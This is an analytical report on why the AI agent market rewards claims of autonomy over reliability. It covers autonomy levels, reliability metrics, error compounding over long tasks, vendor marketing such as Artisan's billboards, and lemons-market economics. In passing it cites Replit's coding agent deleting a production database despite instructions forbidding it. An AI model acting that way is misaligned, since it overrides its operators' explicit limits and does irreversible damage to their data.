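# Why markets reward autonomy claims over reliability, and what that does to agent safety

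## What autonomy and reliability mean in an AI agent

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, such as editing files, sending messages, filling in web forms and making payments. While a chatbot can answer a question about an unpaid invoice, an agent can also pay it. Companies sell agents for customer service, programming, research and office work. Critics of this market say that vendors win customers by advertising an agent's autonomy, or how much it can do alone, while its reliability, or how dependably it does the work, counts for much less. Judging that criticism requires distinguishing the two concepts, which are easy to confuse.

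### Agents and the parties around them

Nobody has settled exactly what counts as an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of thirty prominent products, used a checklist instead. A product had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things in its surroundings as well as converse, and handle vague instructions across a range of related tasks. The breadth requirement suits an index of general-purpose products, but it would exclude an agent that only handles refunds. Vendors sell many such narrow agents, so the looser definition above is better for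 discussing the market.

Several companies are usually involved between training a model and an agent moving someone's money. The model developer trains the model. The vendor wraps it in software (instructions, tools, permissions, memory) and sells the result as an agent. OpenAI does both jobs for its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, is only a vendor. Its Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models, and customers configure them by filling in templates. The buyer is the organisation or person that pays for the agent and deploys it. The user, often an employee of the buyer, gives it tasks. A third party is anyone the agent affects who neither sold nor bought it, such as a supplier who receives the wrong payment or the owner of a website the agent visits.

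Staufer and colleagues describe a working Breeze agent as something HubSpot and its customer build together. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customer has no way to inspect the model. They argue that responsibility can spread along such a chain until no single party clearly holds it. Third parties are in the worst position, since they may have no dealings with the agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms.

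### Autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement" and sort agents into five levels by the user's role. Such scales are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank created for remote-controlled undersea work, and the car industry has its own for self-driving. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five of their levels with one research request. The table does the same with a more ordinary job, paying a small firm's invoices.

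| Level | User's role | How the invoices get paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk runs the process and calls on the agent for single jobs, such as reading the total off a scan. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Clerk and agent plan together and split the pile. The clerk can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the clerk for knowledge or preferences, such as whether a disputed bill should wait. |
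| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and stops only when it gets stuck, lacks a password or needs a signature for a large payment. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays everything. The clerk can read the log and press an emergency stop. |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what an agent is capable of. Agents with the same model and tools can therefore differ in autonomy. Requiring a user to click before each payment lowers an agent's autonomy without changing its abilities. An agent that can only call a calculator may run unsupervised in the background all day, which makes it highly autonomous but not very powerful.

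One product can also span several levels of autonomy. Staufer and colleagues place ordinary chat at level 1 and the "deep research" mode of the same product anywhere from 3 to 5. Business agents often need a person's help during setup, then run at levels 3 to 5 once an incoming email or a changed database record can trigger them. A reader who sees "autonomous" in an advertisement therefore can't tell which mode or task it describes, or who is standing by.

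Feng and colleagues suggest a test for determining an agent's level of autonomy. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If its success rate falls short of a chosen threshold, a user can approve and reject its actions; if it still falls short, the user can give advice, and so on until it passes. The least involvement that gets the agent over the threshold determines its level, so a claim about autonomy means little without a success rate.

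### Reliability

Capability is whether an agent can do a task, while reliability is how it behaves over many attempts, in changed conditions, and when it fails. For other machines, engineers define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this definition does not yet fit agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance the requests and web pages it will meet, and the software around it keeps changing. The paper instead proposes ways to measure four properties that recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power and other industries.

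Consistency means getting the same outcome on the same task. Their example is an airline's agent that receives an identical refund request five times and grants it three times. They score consistency by measuring the success rate p on each task over repeated runs, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging over tasks. The score is 1 if the agent gets the same result every time it repeats a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task scores 0.04. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the others has the same accuracy but scores 1, and its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

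Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions change in ways that should not matter. A booking agent is not robust if it finds the right flight for "Friday morning" but the wrong one for "Friday AM", or if it breaks when a database returns the same fields in a new order.

Predictability means that a user can tell when the agent is likely to fail, usually from the confidence it reports. Suppose a code-reviewing agent reports 90% confidence in warnings that are right 55% of the time. A team that blocks software changes based on those warnings will block many good ones. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer doesn't help users choose which answers to check, even if 70% of its answers are right.

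Bounded harm means that failures do limited damage. Rabanser and colleagues call this property safety, and they deliberately exclude hostile attacks from it. They imagine two file-managing agents that each complete 80% of their tasks, but one sometimes misnames a folder while the other has permanently deleted shared documents. Their safety score multiplies the probability of breaking a rule by the average severity of the breach. They keep it out of the overall reliability figure because an average could hide the catastrophic damage done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

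An AI agent can be capable without being reliable, or the reverse. Replit's coding agent had looked capable in internal assessments, but it deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A hypothetical invoice agent, by contrast, might handle only one supplier's standard form, pay those bills correctly every time and pass everything else to the clerk. It would do very little, but the buyer would know what it would do.

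Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy because current agents are far from error-free. In their tests of 15 models, reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy. They grant that an agent that never erred would be reliable automatically, and that not every reliability property is always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas each time would be consistent but not very useful.

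### Why each depends on the other

The more autonomous an agent is, the more reliable it needs to be. A programmer who reads a suggestion before accepting it loses only a few seconds if it is bad, but when an agent issues refunds unattended, nobody stops a bad refund from going out. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They credit human review for the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability.

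The check is only as good as the attention behind it. Suppose an agent gets ten invoices in a hundred wrong. A clerk who catches eight of the ten lets two through. If a long run of correct payments has taught the clerk to approve by reflex, and the clerk now catches three, seven go through, and the process still has "human approval" on paper. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an open problem at the approver level. Another is that the agent itself has to recognise which actions are serious enough to need approval. (They also allow that people can make things worse, for instance where the material is too complex for the user to follow.)

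Checking also takes the clerk's time, which is much of what the buyer hoped to save. To save that time, the buyer needs the agent itself to provide the dependability that the clerk used to.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

More autonomy usually means more steps between human checks. If each step independently goes right with probability p, and all n steps must go right, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A twenty-step task succeeds about 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and about 36% of the time if each step is 95% reliable. To complete the task 99% of the time, an agent can make an error in only about one step in 2,000.

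In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. The answer is roughly ln s / ln p steps, where p is the accuracy per step. For an even chance of success, that gives about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The optimistic reading is that small gains in accuracy per step make much longer tasks possible. But a buyer watching a demonstration has reason to be cautious, because an agent with 95% accuracy per step completes a five-step demonstration 77% of the time and a forty-step job 13% of the time.

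The formula assumes that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, and that the agent never repairs them. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions for illustration only, and real agents often break them. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs and found that agents corrected 54.8% of their errors in computer-use tasks and 32.8% in web tasks without help, typically within two or three steps. If repaired errors did no lasting damage, those rates would raise the 36% above to about 63% and 50%. That assumption is generous, because among the runs with errors, agents completed only 60% of the tasks where they had repaired every error, and about 20% where they had left some or all unrepaired.

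Models that fix errors at similar rates can differ a lot in how often they finish a task correctly. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 fixed at least one error in 50% of the financial-modelling tasks where it had made any, and finished 45% correctly. For MiniMax M2.5, the figures were 47% and 9%.

Actual results can be much better than the formula predicts. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) gave models chains of up to twenty linked jobs on simulated web services. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single jobs, so the formula predicts that it would pass about 35% of twenty-job chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which counts only the final result and the earlier steps it depends on. The researchers attribute the rest to clustered errors, since a model that succeeds at the early jobs in one simulated service tends to succeed at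 the later ones.

Dependence between steps can also make an agent less reliable. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns, its later steps got worse, though models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents on long tasks rarely detected their first mistake or recovered from it. This finding is in tension with the repair rates in Duan and colleagues' runs, which differences in tasks and models may partly explain. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats pⁿ as "only a baseline" and notes that the true figure can be well above or below it.

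Researchers have not agreed on whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as a task proceeds. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that the risk is constant for each minute a human would need for the task, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord withdrew the idea in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis pointed to a falling risk. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that curves of success against task length cannot establish whether the risk falls, since a mixture of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same apparent decline. Ord notes that two formulas that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ twentyfold for how long a task an agent can complete 99% of the time. A buyer who needs high reliability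 cannot work that length out from a headline success rate, and has to get it from repeated runs of the job in question.

### The thesis and three explanations

This report examines the thesis that the market pays vendors more for claims of autonomy than for reliability, and that this makes agents less safe. One explanation is that buyers cannot see reliability before they pay, so vendors earn little extra by investing in it. An opposing view is that the market works and is correcting itself, because buyers choose agents that are good enough given the supervision they plan to provide, and drop the ones that fail. Another explanation is that when harm falls on third parties, neither vendor nor buyer bears its full cost, so both have too little reason to prevent it.

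## How vendors advertise AI agents

Business software is usually sold as a tool for employees, but many vendors of AI agents present their product as the employee, calling it a "digital worker", an "AI employee" or a "coworker". Salesforce, Microsoft, Workday and SAP all make some version of this pitch, according to The AI Economy's *ServiceNow's AI Specialists Are Coming for Every Corner of the Enterprise* (2026). The advertisements mainly claim that the agent does a person's job, works without human input, handles any task, and costs a fraction of a wage.

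### What vendors claim

Some vendors advertise agents for specific jobs. In August 2026, CollectivIQ, a Boston software company, launched "Digital Direct Reports", agents for roles such as recruitment, project management and software engineering (Mitchell, 2026, *CollectivIQ launches AI workers for workplace roles*). A direct report is an employee who answers to a particular manager. Larger companies prefer "coworker", which doesn't specify how much of a person's job the agent does. OpenAI used the word in February 2026 for the agents on its Frontier platform (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils Platform to Help Companies Deploy ‘AI Coworkers’*). In October, Google announced "coworker agents" with their own identities and email addresses.

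In May 2026 ServiceNow, whose software handles IT requests and other internal work for large organisations, announced that its new AI "specialists" would deliver outcomes "from start to finish, without human intervention" (ServiceNow, 2026). Fortune (2026) described them in the same words. In its press release, ServiceNow also described the specialists as working "alongside humans" and said people would stay involved in investigating security incidents. On the five-level scale of autonomy, the first description is level 5, where the user watches, and the second could be level 2, where the user shares the work. Both could be true if the agents close routine cases alone and people take the rest, but a buyer can't tell from the release which cases count as routine.

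Google made the broadest claim about tasks when it called its October product a "single, universal agent" for work (The American Bazaar, *Google launches Gemini agent as AI giants race to build autonomous workers*, 2026). The agent answers questions, creates content, writes and runs code, and can keep working for hours or days after the employee leaves the computer. On its Frontier product page, OpenAI offers agents for financial forecasting, software engineering, customer support and procurement, and cites customers who use AI to predict the impacts of natural disasters and support drug approvals.

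Claims about wages come mostly from smaller vendors. The San Francisco startup Artisan advertised a sales agent that worked with "no human input" and cost 96% less than hiring a person, according to PetaPixel's *Billboards Around San Francisco Urge You to ‘Stop Hiring Humans’*. Artisan's chief executive later gave the agent's old price as $2,500 a month. If it cost that much when the advertisement ran, a person would have to cost $750,000 a year for the 96% figure to hold, so Artisan was presumably comparing the cost of each email or sales lead. 11x, another sales-agent vendor, tells buyers in *Digital Workers* (2026) that the cost of each sales meeting often falls by half or more, but gives no sample or source for the figure.

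Vendors publish some performance figures. ServiceNow reports that its help-desk agent resolves cases 99% faster than its human staff, and that the specialists for departments such as HR and finance resolve 91% of cases "without reassignment". The second figure is a weak measure of reliability because it includes cases closed with a wrong answer, as long as nobody reassigns them. Neither figure measures how consistent the agent's answers are or how serious its mistakes are. Vendors are more forthcoming about controls that can limit the damage from a failure, which they advertise alongside autonomy. ServiceNow advertises audit trails and limited permissions, and Google advertises sandboxing, which confines an agent to a sealed-off environment.

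### Artisan and "Stop Hiring Humans"

Artisan sells Ava, an "AI BDR". A business development representative, or BDR, is a junior salesperson who finds potential customers, contacts them and books meetings for senior colleagues. Y Combinator, a startup investor that backed Artisan, published the launch announcement for the first version of Ava, which searched a database of 270 million contacts, then wrote and sent emails "on autopilot". When Artisan announced its $7.3 million seed round, it described its mission as creating "fully autonomous AI employees".

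In late 2024 Artisan, which sells AI sales agents, put up posters across San Francisco with the slogan "Stop Hiring Humans". Other posters read "Hire Artisans, not humans" and promised that Artisans "won't complain about work-life balance". In Startups Magazine's *Clickbait “stop hiring humans” marketing campaign made Artisan go viral*, chief executive Jaspar Carmichael-Jack said that the goal was "always to rage bait" and that the company didn't want people to stop hiring humans. He told Skokleska, in *Dystopian Marketing or Bold Innovation*, that new sales agents were appearing every week and that Artisan wanted buyers to think of it first when they heard "AI employee".

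Artisan says the campaign paid off. Carmichael-Jack credited it with thousands of sales meetings and called October and November the company's best months so far, with over $2 million in new annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions). Carmichael-Jack (2026) wrote in *Why we put "stop hiring humans" on billboards* that the billboards in San Francisco and New York cost $2 million and brought in "millions" in recurring revenue. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many of the new customers would have signed up anyway. Growth also slowed afterwards. At the pace of those two months, Artisan would have added about $18 million over the next year and a half. Its total in May 2026 was only about $10 million, so either new sales fell or many customers left.

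SaaStr, a media and events business for software companies and itself an Artisan customer, provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. It reports that Artisan ran less provocative campaigns between its big pushes, and that these worked less well. This is evidence that provocative advertising works, but weaker evidence that autonomy claims do, because nobody reports that Artisan ever tried a campaign about how dependable Ava was.

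Artisan's later announcements show more clearly than its earlier ones what its product did. In *Artisan raises $25M series A*, published in April 2025, Carmichael-Jack (2025) said that Ava wrote and sent messages "without human input" and booked meetings, "all automatically". The company launched a rebuilt version in May 2026. In *Artisan launches Ava 2.0, the autonomous AI BDR built for enterprise*, Carmichael-Jack (2026) explained that with the old version, a human "still reviewed every reply, booked every meeting" and managed the campaigns' performance by hand. That account is consistent with the 2025 claim about sending messages, but not with the one about booking meetings.

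Ava 2.0 can answer replies and book meetings itself. Carmichael-Jack, posting as Jaspar on the launch site Product Hunt, promised "No human in the loop" in *Ava 2.0*. When a reader asked questions, the same account said Ava passes any uncertain cases to a human. Customers can also require approval at any stage, though over 90% run Ava autonomously within limits they set, according to Artisan's *The AI sales org chart*.

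The results Artisan shares are mostly response rates. SaaStr sent 7,000 emails through the older Ava in six weeks and got positive replies to 3.6% of them. CookUnity, a meal company, had two months of results that Carmichael-Jack called "terrible", then adjusted its messages and targets until a booked meeting cost under $50. A buyer can judge from a response rate whether the emails sell, but not how many of the other 96% of SaaStr's emails contained a false statement or went to someone who should never have been emailed.

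Artisan retired the slogan in August 2026 and announced that it was hiring its first human BDR. The new employee will make phone calls while Ava handles the lists, emails, records and scheduling. Carmichael-Jack writes that people are better at cold calls and that the law bars AI from making them, and he calls both the slogan and the hire "the right call". Artisan still advertised Ava as autonomous that month, on a product page titled *Meet Ava, the only autonomous BDR*. TitanX, a rival vendor, reported that a billboard was still up in Manhattan. Artisan also advertised on Y Combinator's site for someone to devise more "bold stunts" like the billboards.

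### The argument over "coworkers"

The Artisan posters prompted McPartlin, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, to write *The “AI Agent As Coworker” Narrative Is Nonsense*, which makes five objections to the whole idea of the agent as a colleague. The idea benefits the vendors who promote it. "Digital labor" is just automation under a new name. Vendors stretch the word "agent" to cover assistants and older products. Comparing software with employees misleads buyers and demeans the people who do the work. Vendors also exaggerate the returns, since many of the agents on sale handle only single tasks.

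McPartlin cites a decade of Forrester studies in which a boom in sales technology did little for sellers' productivity. This is a reason for caution about the returns from AI agents, but the comparison is imperfect because most of that technology helped salespeople do their work, whereas an agent such as Ava 2.0 does part of it for them. Forrester also published a more optimistic companion piece by McPartlin's colleague Seth Marrs.

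Carmichael-Jack defends the slogan by saying it was about "a category of work", not humans at large. The category was mass emailing and list-building, which the essay describes as misery for the people who do it. On this reading, the billboard described the work Ava was for without making any claim about how well Ava would do it. 11x makes a similar distinction in its guide to "AI employees", which says that they enhance a sales team and don't replace it.

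The defence works for a three-word provocation that few buyers would take literally. It is much weaker for the April 2025 funding announcement, which said that Artisan's AI employees would "fully take over specific jobs" and were "not assistants". Those statements describe what the product does, and a buyer could reasonably rely on them.

*Leveraging Digital Colleagues for Enterprise Value*, from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research, also makes a case for the coworker language that has nothing to do with selling. It argues that organisations that treat AI as a colleague redesign their work around it, while those that treat it as a tool only improve their prompts. Its survey of 132 organisations found that those that had redesigned their workflows reported more value, but didn't test whether the word "colleague" led anyone to redesign anything. The colleague the paper describes also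 differs sharply from the advertised one, because it "seeks human approval for consequential decisions". Most of the organisations kept people involved in the majority of the agents' decisions.

### Agent washing

Buyers face exaggerated claims about real agents and also agent washing, in which a vendor sells ordinary automation or a chatbot as an agent. Gartner (2025), a research firm that advises technology buyers, popularised the term in a June 2025 press release, where it also predicted that many projects would be cancelled. It estimated that "only about 130 of the thousands" of agentic AI vendors were real, and outlets such as the Cyprus Mail (2025) repeated the figure.

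Gartner has published very little of its method. Its release doesn't name the 130 vendors, specify how many thousands it started from, or state whether anyone tested the products. The only criterion it gives is "substantial agentic capabilities", which it doesn't define, and it refers readers to a report for paying clients. Without the total, readers can't calculate what share the 130 vendors represent, which would be 6.5% of 2,000 but 2.6% of 5,000.

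The missing definition matters more, since people disagree about what an agent is. Two months later, Gartner (2025) described agents as able to perform "complex, end-to-end tasks", in contrast to assistants. Applied strictly, that test could exclude many narrow agents. The estimate is also old. Gartner's analyst argued at the time that models were too immature to pursue complex goals on their own, and models have improved greatly since. A vendor that failed in June 2025 might pass today by putting a newer model in the same software. The figure is best read as one firm's judgement that relabelling was common in mid-2025.

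In 2019 the London investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European "AI" startups and found no evidence of AI in 40% of them, as TechHQ's *AI will attract investors, but only substance pays* (2019) reported. MMC's researchers read each company's website, marketing and product documents. The firm's David Kelnar described companies that "people assume and think are AI companies", which suggests that outsiders had applied some of the labels.

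Gartner's warning about supply-chain planning is more useful to a buyer because it specifies what a vendor would have to show. Companies use planning software to decide, for example, how much stock to order and where to send it. Gartner (2026) defines truly autonomous planning as a system generating plans, picking the best one and carrying it out without human intervention. In May 2026, most products fell short of this. Most of their agentic features interpreted questions, made recommendations or offered conversational help, which makes software easier to use but doesn't change how people make decisions. Gartner concluded that vendors who claim end-to-end autonomy before 2027 are overstating what is possible. It still recommended agents for frequent, well-defined jobs where errors do little harm, such as forecasting demand for products with stable sales.

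### Why vendors sell agents as workers

One reason is that companies typically spend far more on salaries than on software, so a vendor that can price its product against wages has more room to grow. McPartlin notes that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, has called digital labour a trillion-dollar opportunity. Buyers may also compare agents with wages. Paul Roetzer of the consultancy SmarterX describes executives as reasoning that an agent's return goes up if it can replace five people. This gives vendors a reason to stress autonomy, since time spent checking an agent's work reduces the saving.

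Vendors also take this message to investors. ServiceNow held its Financial Analyst Day on 4 May 2026, the day before it announced the new specialists. Executives presented the "Autonomous Workforce" as part of a plan to pass $30 billion in yearly subscription revenue by 2030, according to MEA Tech Watch's *ServiceNow turns enterprise AI chaos into control*. An investor valuing a company years ahead may care more about how many jobs its agents could eventually do than how often they fail this year.

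A broad claim also suits a product whose uses nobody knows yet. A vendor of payroll software can list what it does, but a vendor of general-purpose agents often learns from its customers what the agents are good for. According to MIT CISR, the Australian law firm Mallesons identified close to 300 possible uses for the legal AI system Harvey before rolling it out widely. OpenAI sends engineers to work inside customers' businesses and design the agents with them. Vendors who call such an agent a "coworker" are partly admitting that the buyer will have to find work for it. The same uncertainty makes a general reliability figure hard to publish, since the vendor would first have to know which tasks to measure.

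### Whether AI claims attract money

The law firm Debevoise, which advises on company sales, writes in *AI Washing* (2026) that phrases such as "AI-powered" can "meaningfully lift a company's valuation" and attract customers. This is a professional judgement, not backed by data. Researchers have tested the effect on investors, with mixed results.

The best evidence concerns share prices. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, studied non-financial companies listed on China's mainland stock exchanges from 2018 to mid-2025. They measured each company's talk by multiplying the frequency of AI keywords in its financial reports by an AI model's rating of how much its investor slides exaggerated. They measured its actions by its core algorithm patents, its AI-related intangible assets and the pay of its key technical staff. A company's talk did not predict its later actions.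 The companies that exaggerated most had unusually high share returns three to six months after the disclosure and unusually low ones at six to twelve months.

Wen and Guo also found that long-term investors, such as social security funds, reduced their holdings in the companies that exaggerated, and that visiting the companies helped these investors spot the exaggeration. Wen and Guo summarise an earlier study of US companies, Li (2025), which found a similar short-lived premium. Over the following 180 trading days, only companies that had actually invested in AI did better than expected. So exaggeration seems to lift the share price for a few months, which may be long enough for a company that needs to raise money, or for managers whose bonuses depend on that price.

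*Do AI startups receive systematically higher funding than non-AI startups* (Sudarmaji, 2026) compared the latest funding of 2,850 companies and found no funding premium for AI startups. They averaged $115.18 million, against $117.98 million for the others, and the AI label still made no significant difference after controls for age, size, market and industry. However, the data inspire little confidence because they come from a public collection on the website Kaggle, and the paper doesn't explain who gathered them or how. The companies are spread almost evenly across eight funding stages, from the earliest round to a stock-market listing, with 333 to 355 in each, although most real startups never get near a listing. The number of AI startups is also inconsistent, at 924 in the breakdown by stage and 1,156 in the text.

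At Carta, which keeps ownership records for startups, Walker (2026), in *Do You Have to Build AI to Raise VC Money Today*, looked at 23,680 companies that had raised between $250,000 and $5 million. AI companies dominated early funding for business software but not for every other sector. *VCs are growing wary of ‘AI-washing’* (Masin, 2025) reports that AI companies took about 41% of all venture capital in the first quarter of 2025. These figures don't show whether investors favour AI companies because the label impresses them or because the products are good. Masin, who runs an AI company, believes that the label alone used to be enough and that investors have since become harder to fool.

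All of these studies measure talk about AI in general, and none compares claims of autonomy with claims of reliability. Criminal cases deal more directly with claims of autonomy. Risk Management Magazine's *Criminally Overhyped* (2026) reports that US prosecutors charged the former chief executive of Nate, a shopping app, in April 2025 with attempting to defraud investors of $40 million. The pitch to investors had described the app as "fully automated".

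## The case that buyers cannot see reliability and so pay for claims

A court may punish a false claim years after a vendor makes it, but a buyer has to decide whether to believe the claim before paying. By then the vendor has usually tested its agent and watched it work for other customers, while the buyer has only an advertisement, a demonstration and perhaps a short trial. Economists call this an information asymmetry, because the seller knows more than the buyer about the product's quality. The explanation that buyers cannot see reliability, or the information explanation, depends on this asymmetry.

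### A lemons market for agents

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) built the standard model around used cars. After driving a car for some months, the owner knows whether it is good or a lemon, American slang for a bad car. Buyers can't tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The cars still on sale are then worse on average, and buyers offer even less.

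This could happen with agents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reliable agent is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to supply. An overclaimed agent, which its vendor advertises in the same words, is worth 20 and costs 10. If buyers could tell them apart, both kinds would sell, at different prices. If buyers can't, and half the agents on offer are reliable, the average agent is worth 60 and nobody will pay more than that. Vendors of reliable agents lose 10 on every sale, so they leave. Once buyers realise that only overclaimed agents remain, the price falls to 20.

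The outcome depends on the initial share of vendors who are reliable, q. Buyers will pay up to 20 + 80q, so reliable vendors can't cover their costs of 70 if q is below 62.5%.

| Share of reliable vendors | Most that buyers will pay | Reliable vendor's profit per sale | Overclaimer's profit per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | −10 | 50 |
| 62.5% | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| 80% | 84 | 14 | 74 |
| 100% | 100 | 30 | 90 |

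Once the market has collapsed, nobody is cheated, because buyers pay 20 for agents worth 20. The loss comes from sales that no longer happen. With fifty vendors of each kind selling one agent apiece, the market could have created 2,000 of value above cost, but it now creates 500. Akerlof likewise argues that the cost of dishonesty in general includes the honest business it drives out, as well as the money buyers lose to cheats.

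A market above the 62.5% threshold isn't safe either. Above it, reliable vendors can afford to stay, but the threshold is calculated on the assumption that they remain reliable. When 80% of vendors are reliable, any one of them could raise its profit from 14 to almost 74 by making its agents less reliable. An overclaimer that became reliable would earn less. In a market of 100 vendors, it would spend an extra 60 on each agent and raise the average value, and so the price, by 0.80. Its 99 rivals would get the same 0.80 without spending anything.

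With many grades of quality, trade can stop altogether. In Akerlof's own example, the values owners place on their cars are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners who value their car at 1 or less will sell. Those cars are worth 0.5 on average to their owners and 0.75 to buyers, so nobody will pay 1. The same thing happens at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

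The process should be slower for software vendors than for car owners. Much of the cost of a reliable agent comes before the first sale, in engineering and testing, so a vendor that has already spent the money may keep selling at a price that never recovers it. The damage would come later, when the vendor decides how much to spend on the next version.

### What a demonstration can show

The lemons model applies only if buyers can't see reliability. Autonomy is much easier to see, because a single run is enough to show that an agent can find a flight, fill in the forms and pay without anyone touching the keyboard.

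The same run gives very little evidence of how often the agent would succeed. Suppose a buyer thinks an agent is equally likely to have a success rate of 99% or 80%. After watching one successful demonstration, the buyer should raise the chance that it is the better agent from 50% to only about 55%. A recorded demonstration is even weaker evidence, because an agent that fails half the time will produce at least one clean recording in five attempts 97% of the time.

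Establishing reliability takes many runs. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 5% of the time, a buyer needs to see 59 independent runs without a failure. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 such runs, and below 0.1% about 3,000. If checking each result takes twenty minutes, grading 299 runs takes about 100 hours, and that covers only one type of task under one set of conditions. Rare disasters are the hardest to catch. If an agent deletes a database once in every 2,000 jobs, a test of 299 runs has only about a one in seven chance of revealing it.

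This problem is much smaller for some buyers. A company whose agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month gets 299 runs in about a day, although it still has to check them. A software team can often grade an agent's code automatically. The information explanation is therefore strongest for long or unusual jobs whose results take an expert to judge, and for failures that are rare but serious.

### When a claim carries information

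A vendor can tell buyers that its agent is reliable, but an overclaimer can say the same thing just as easily. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) examines the consequences for a market where AI agents hire other AI agents. For example, an agent reviewing a contract might search a public directory for another agent to summarise the clauses about which party compensates the other. Each directory entry lists an agent's skills and how to send it a request. It has no field for how often the agent's answers are right, so an agent that mixes up the two parties can have the same entry as one that doesn't.

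In Mittal's model, each agent has a true reliability, the probability that its result is correct, and an advertised skill, which its entry either lists or leaves out. The customer sees only the advertised skill. If a phrase such as "enterprise-grade" convinced customers that an agent was reliable, every provider of an unreliable agent would start using it, because it costs nothing, and customers would have no reason to keep believing it. Economists call such costless statements cheap talk. In the model, customers end up treating everyone who makes the claim alike, so a provider that spends money on reliability earns nothing back.

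Customers can learn something from a claim if it costs more to make falsely than truthfully. Mittal uses g for what an unreliable provider gains by being taken for a reliable one. If a reliable provider can pass a test for free and an unreliable one would have to spend c to fake a pass, customers can tell the two apart when c is greater than g, because faking would cost more than it gains. If the test costs even a reliable provider h, then h must be no more than g, and the faker's total cost, h + c, must be greater than g.

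In the numerical example, g is 80, the gap between an agent worth 100 and one worth 20. Suppose an audit costs a reliable vendor 10 for each agent it sells, and faking a pass costs more than 80. The reliable vendor keeps 20 on each sale after paying for the audit and the agent, while a vendor that sells the worse agent honestly keeps 10, so the reliable agent is more profitable. But if the audit costs 25, the reliable vendor keeps only 5, and vendors make more money selling the worse agent even though the audit lets buyers tell the two apart.

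Mittal suggests several ways to deter overclaiming. Directory entries could state a measured success rate, with the name and date of the benchmark and the software version. Customers could set trial tasks whose answers they already know, or rely on a signed report from an outside tester. A shared record of past results would penalize a provider later for being caught. These remedies need tasks with checkable answers and providers that can't escape a bad record by changing their names. Where either is missing, Mittal accepts that the problem may have no solution of this kind.

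Mittal argues all of this without measurements from a real market. The paper simulates two markets, each starting with half its providers investing in reliability. Where nobody checks claims, almost all of those providers stop investing within a few rounds. Where providers lose more than they gain by overclaiming, the share that invests settles at 58%. But the simulation contains no AI models. It uses reliabilities of 55% and 92% that Mittal chose, and its providers follow the theory's assumptions, so it could hardly have come out differently. Mittal acknowledges this. The paper's evidence that confident mistakes are common comes from benchmarks published in 2022 and 2023, which tested much weaker models than today's.

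Companies also buy agents differently from how agents hire each other. A company can run a pilot, call an existing customer and negotiate a contract, none of which is practical for an agent that needs a summary in the next few seconds. But an agent that makes thousands of small purchases can learn from its mistakes faster than a company that signs one contract a year.

The lemons model also explains only half of the thesis that the market favours autonomy claims over reliability. It explains why vendors cannot charge more for reliability, but its buyers discount everyone's claims, so no vendor gains by making bolder ones. Autonomy claims can benefit vendors only if some buyers believe them, or if buyers value autonomy and can partly check it for themselves. A demonstration lets buyers do this, so a theory about work that is only partly measurable fits vendors better than the lemons model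 alone.

### Dividing engineers between abilities and dependability

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts. The "agent" in their title is a person who works for someone else. If a factory pays workers per item and can't easily check quality, they may make more items of lower quality. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

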